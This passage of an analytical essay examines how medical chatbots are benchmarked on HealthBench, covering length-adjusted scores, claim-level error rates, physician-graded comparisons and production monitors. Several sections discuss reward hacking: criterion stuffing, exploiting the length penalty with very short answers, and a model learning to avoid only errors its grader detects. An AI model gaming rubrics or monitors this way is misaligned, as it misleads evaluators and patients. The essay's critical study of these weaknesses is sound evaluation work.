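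When Zhao and colleagues adjusted all ten systems' scores for answer length, the ranking did not change on tasks based on real laboratory reports and changed only slightly on the simpler scenarios. This is probably because the systems were already far apart, with scores on the simpler scenarios ranging from 29 to 66. By contrast, the five OpenAI models in the April comparison were within 8.5 points of one another, so a deduction of 13.3 points could move one from first place to last.

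### When the adjusted score becomes the target

*MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) describes a system of the same name, a chain of seven agents built on Google's Gemini models. When its developers tested it on HealthBench Professional, its answers averaged 4,383 characters and lost points under the benchmark's length correction. The developers then told the agents that write and check the final answer to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters, cutting wordiness but never clinical content. The average length fell to 2,789 characters, and the score rose from 61.7 to 62.7 with GPT-5.4 as the grader.

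Cutting 1,594 characters reduces the length deduction by about 4.7 points, but the score rose by only 1.1, so the shorter answers must have earned roughly 3.6 fewer points on the rubric itself. Cruz and Rey-Blanco conclude from a drop in zero-scoring answers, from 83 to 80, that the cap removed none of the clinical details that the rubrics reward. That count misses answers that lost only some of their points. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, the score fell from 67.7 to 65.9.

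A busy clinician might still prefer the shorter answers, but no clinician compared the two versions. Cruz and Rey-Blanco warn that the penalty may discourage references, caveats and contraindications that matter to a particular patient. They suggest having clinicians judge how quality changes with length, and excluding references from the character count.

MDIA's developers changed only the instructions, so this is not overoptimization in training. If a developer used the same formula as a reward, however, it would be a weak defence against criterion stuffing. Suppose a HealthBench rubric has eleven equal criteria, each worth 9.1 points. The formula deducts 0.6 points for a 100-character sentence, so adding one raises the expected score if it has more than about a 7% chance of meeting a new criterion. In the earlier FORK example, the chance had to be above 43%. The formula would discourage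 long passages that meet no new criteria, but short mentions of likely checklist items would still raise the expected score.

Very short answers could also exploit the length penalty. A reply of a few words that earned no points before the adjustment would still receive almost 12 points on HealthBench and almost 16 on HealthBench Hard after it. OpenAI does not mention the penalty in its models' prompts, which keeps them from shortening an answer just for the test. But this does not rule out choosing or training models by their adjusted scores.

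How developers run a test can affect the score as much as answer length does. About a fifth of the conversations in HealthBench Professional contain a follow-up message from the user. When Cruz and Rey-Blanco passed the whole conversation to MDIA rather than only the last message, and also switched to a newer Gemini model, MDIA's score rose by 6.3 points. OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's published results after finding a misconfiguration in its evaluations.

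### More accurate claims, but more of them

Adjusting scores for answer length does not measure errors. OpenAI measured GPT-5.5's errors separately, using ChatGPT conversations on all topics, not just medicine, in which users had reported a factual mistake. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often because, according to OpenAI, it tends to make more claims per answer.

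A modest increase in the number of claims can produce this result. Suppose that 5% of GPT-5.4's claims are wrong and that errors are independent. An answer with 20 claims has a 64% chance of containing at least one error. If GPT-5.5's claims are 23% less likely to be wrong, its error rate is 3.85%. With 25 claims per answer, the chance of at least one error is about 62%, a relative drop of only about 3%.

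Mahmoud and colleagues found a less favourable version of this pattern in their small model, which made more claims but no more accurate ones. Someone who looks up one fact benefits from the 23% improvement, but a parent who follows every instruction in an answer about a feverish baby gets an improvement much closer to the 3%.

Later models seem to have done better. In August, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna on difficult medical, legal and financial prompts, using a language model to search the web for evidence of errors in their answers. Both models made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI measured the share of answers with an error as well as the share of wrong claims, so a model could not improve on both measures just by adding obvious truths. But it pooled the three subjects, so the improvement in medicine alone could be larger or smaller.

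### OpenAI's comparison with physicians

In June 2026, OpenAI published a comparison graded by physicians rather than a language model. Physicians with unlimited time and internet access, but no AI, wrote answers to representative health conversations. A separate panel of physicians then compared these with answers from several models for accuracy, completeness, communication, instruction following and how well they helped with a health decision. The panel reviewed 3,500 answers in all.

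The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above both the physicians and the older models on every quality. It also found fewer specific faults in GPT-5.5 Instant's answers, which were less likely to miss a warning sign or a needed referral, fail to ask for missing information, or ignore what care is available locally.

The comparison addresses some weaknesses of the studies that compared chatbots with hurried inbox replies. These physicians had no time limit, and the panel looked for faults as well as giving ratings. A missed referral is more concrete than a general lack of quality, so raters are less likely to overlook it when an answer is kind or well organised.

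But OpenAI's network of physicians also defines what a good answer is. Its members review example answers and describe ideal behaviour, and OpenAI turns their feedback into rubrics and evaluation criteria. If the panel shares the network's preferences, a model developed to satisfy the network will do well with the panel, even where those preferences don't help patients. An outside panel with its own instructions would be a better check.

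The raters were also physicians, whereas many people who ask ChatGPT about their health are not. A physician can find the important sentence in a long answer and recognise a stock warning. In its account, OpenAI does not mention whether the raters knew who had written each answer, or whether the physician-written answers were as long as the model's. Outside rating studies suggest that both factors could affect the result.

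Physicians also do poorly on HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's benchmark for clinicians. Cruz and Rey-Blanco cite a score of 43.7 for physician-written answers. OpenAI later reported an adjusted score of 64.7 for GPT-6 Astra. The models may give better answers, but the gap could also arise because a rubric takes away points for every omitted item, including those an experienced physician would leave out on purpose.

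OpenAI's publications are not fully consistent about GPT-5.5 Instant. In June, the company described the model as similar to its frontier models on a combination of health evaluations that includes HealthBench Professional. In the August figures, GPT-5.5 Instant scores 38.4 on HealthBench Professional after adjustment, against 51.8 for the full GPT-5.5 in April. The company may have tested different versions or settings, or higher scores on the other evaluations may have offset the gap. Outsiders cannot check this without the individual answers and grades.

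### Errors in real conversations

OpenAI also runs automated monitors on real health conversations, which total billions of messages a week. Over the two months before the June announcement, the share of answers with at least one flagged factual problem fell by 71%. This measure has an advantage over benchmarks because it covers the questions people really ask.

Shorter answers contain fewer claims that could be wrong, so they would lower the share of answers with errors even if accuracy did not improve. This is unlikely to explain the drop here, because GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI released during this period, gave slightly longer answers than GPT-5.3 Instant on all four HealthBench tests.

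The fall's benefit to patients is harder to determine, partly because OpenAI does not give the starting rate. A fall from 10% to 2.9% would spare far more people an error than a fall from 1% to 0.29%. The monitor also counts only the problems it can detect. If OpenAI trained the model with a similar grader, the model may have learned to avoid the errors that both can detect while still making others. Physicians could check a sample of unflagged answers to estimate how many errors the monitor misses.

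The monitor also checks facts, so it might miss bad advice that contains no false statements. For example, it might not flag a reply that correctly describes ten causes of chest pain but never mentions an ambulance.

### Why length does not reveal the reward

GPT-5.1's answers may be long because OpenAI trained it on a score that favours length, but their length alone doesn't establish this, because instructions can change length just as much. When Zhao and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro for detailed rather than concise answers, the median length rose almost fourfold. By comparison, GPT-5.1's answers were only 2.4 times as long as GPT-6 Astra's. MDIA's answers became 36% shorter without any training.

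A commercial chatbot's habits have many other possible sources. The developer writes example answers and behaviour guidelines, trains on several rewards at once, chooses among many trained versions and sets a default verbosity. OpenAI's system cards say that its models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, but do not describe the rewards for health answers. A stock warning could come from a rubric that gives points for warnings, from a written policy, or from medical websites in the training data.

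The same uncertainty applies to good behaviour. Newer models write shorter answers. OpenAI may have fixed a faulty reward, or it may have told the models to be brief while the faulty reward still affected their answers in other ways.

Mahmoud and colleagues could attribute longer answers to training because they compared the same model before and after it. Outsiders cannot make that comparison for ChatGPT, but OpenAI could test the model with the same instructions before and after each stage of training and publish the answer lengths, error counts and scores.

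### Measuring what happens to patients

Even that would not show whether a longer or shorter answer changes what a patient does. The hospital experiment by Chen and colleagues cannot show this either, because it compared having a chatbot with not having one. To find out whether a particular reward harms patients, a developer would need to randomly assign users to two versions of one model that differ only in that reward.

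Such a trial would have to be large, because serious harm is rare. Suppose 2% of people using one version delay care they urgently need, compared with 1.8% of people using the other. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 73,000 people in each group, by the standard sample-size formula. The total of 146,000 is far more than most academic studies can recruit, but it is less than 0.1% of the people who ask ChatGPT about their health each week.

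OpenAI runs online experiments with new models, and the results do not always match those of its tests. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on a test of simulated conversations about self-harm, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses in its online experiments. The simulated users may have been unrealistically difficult, or the online measurements may have missed rare failures.

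The main difficulty in a medical trial would be finding out what happened after the conversation. ChatGPT's records contain its advice about a baby's fever, for example, but usually not whether the parent went to a doctor that night. Researchers would have to ask participants afterwards or, with their consent, link the conversations to medical records.
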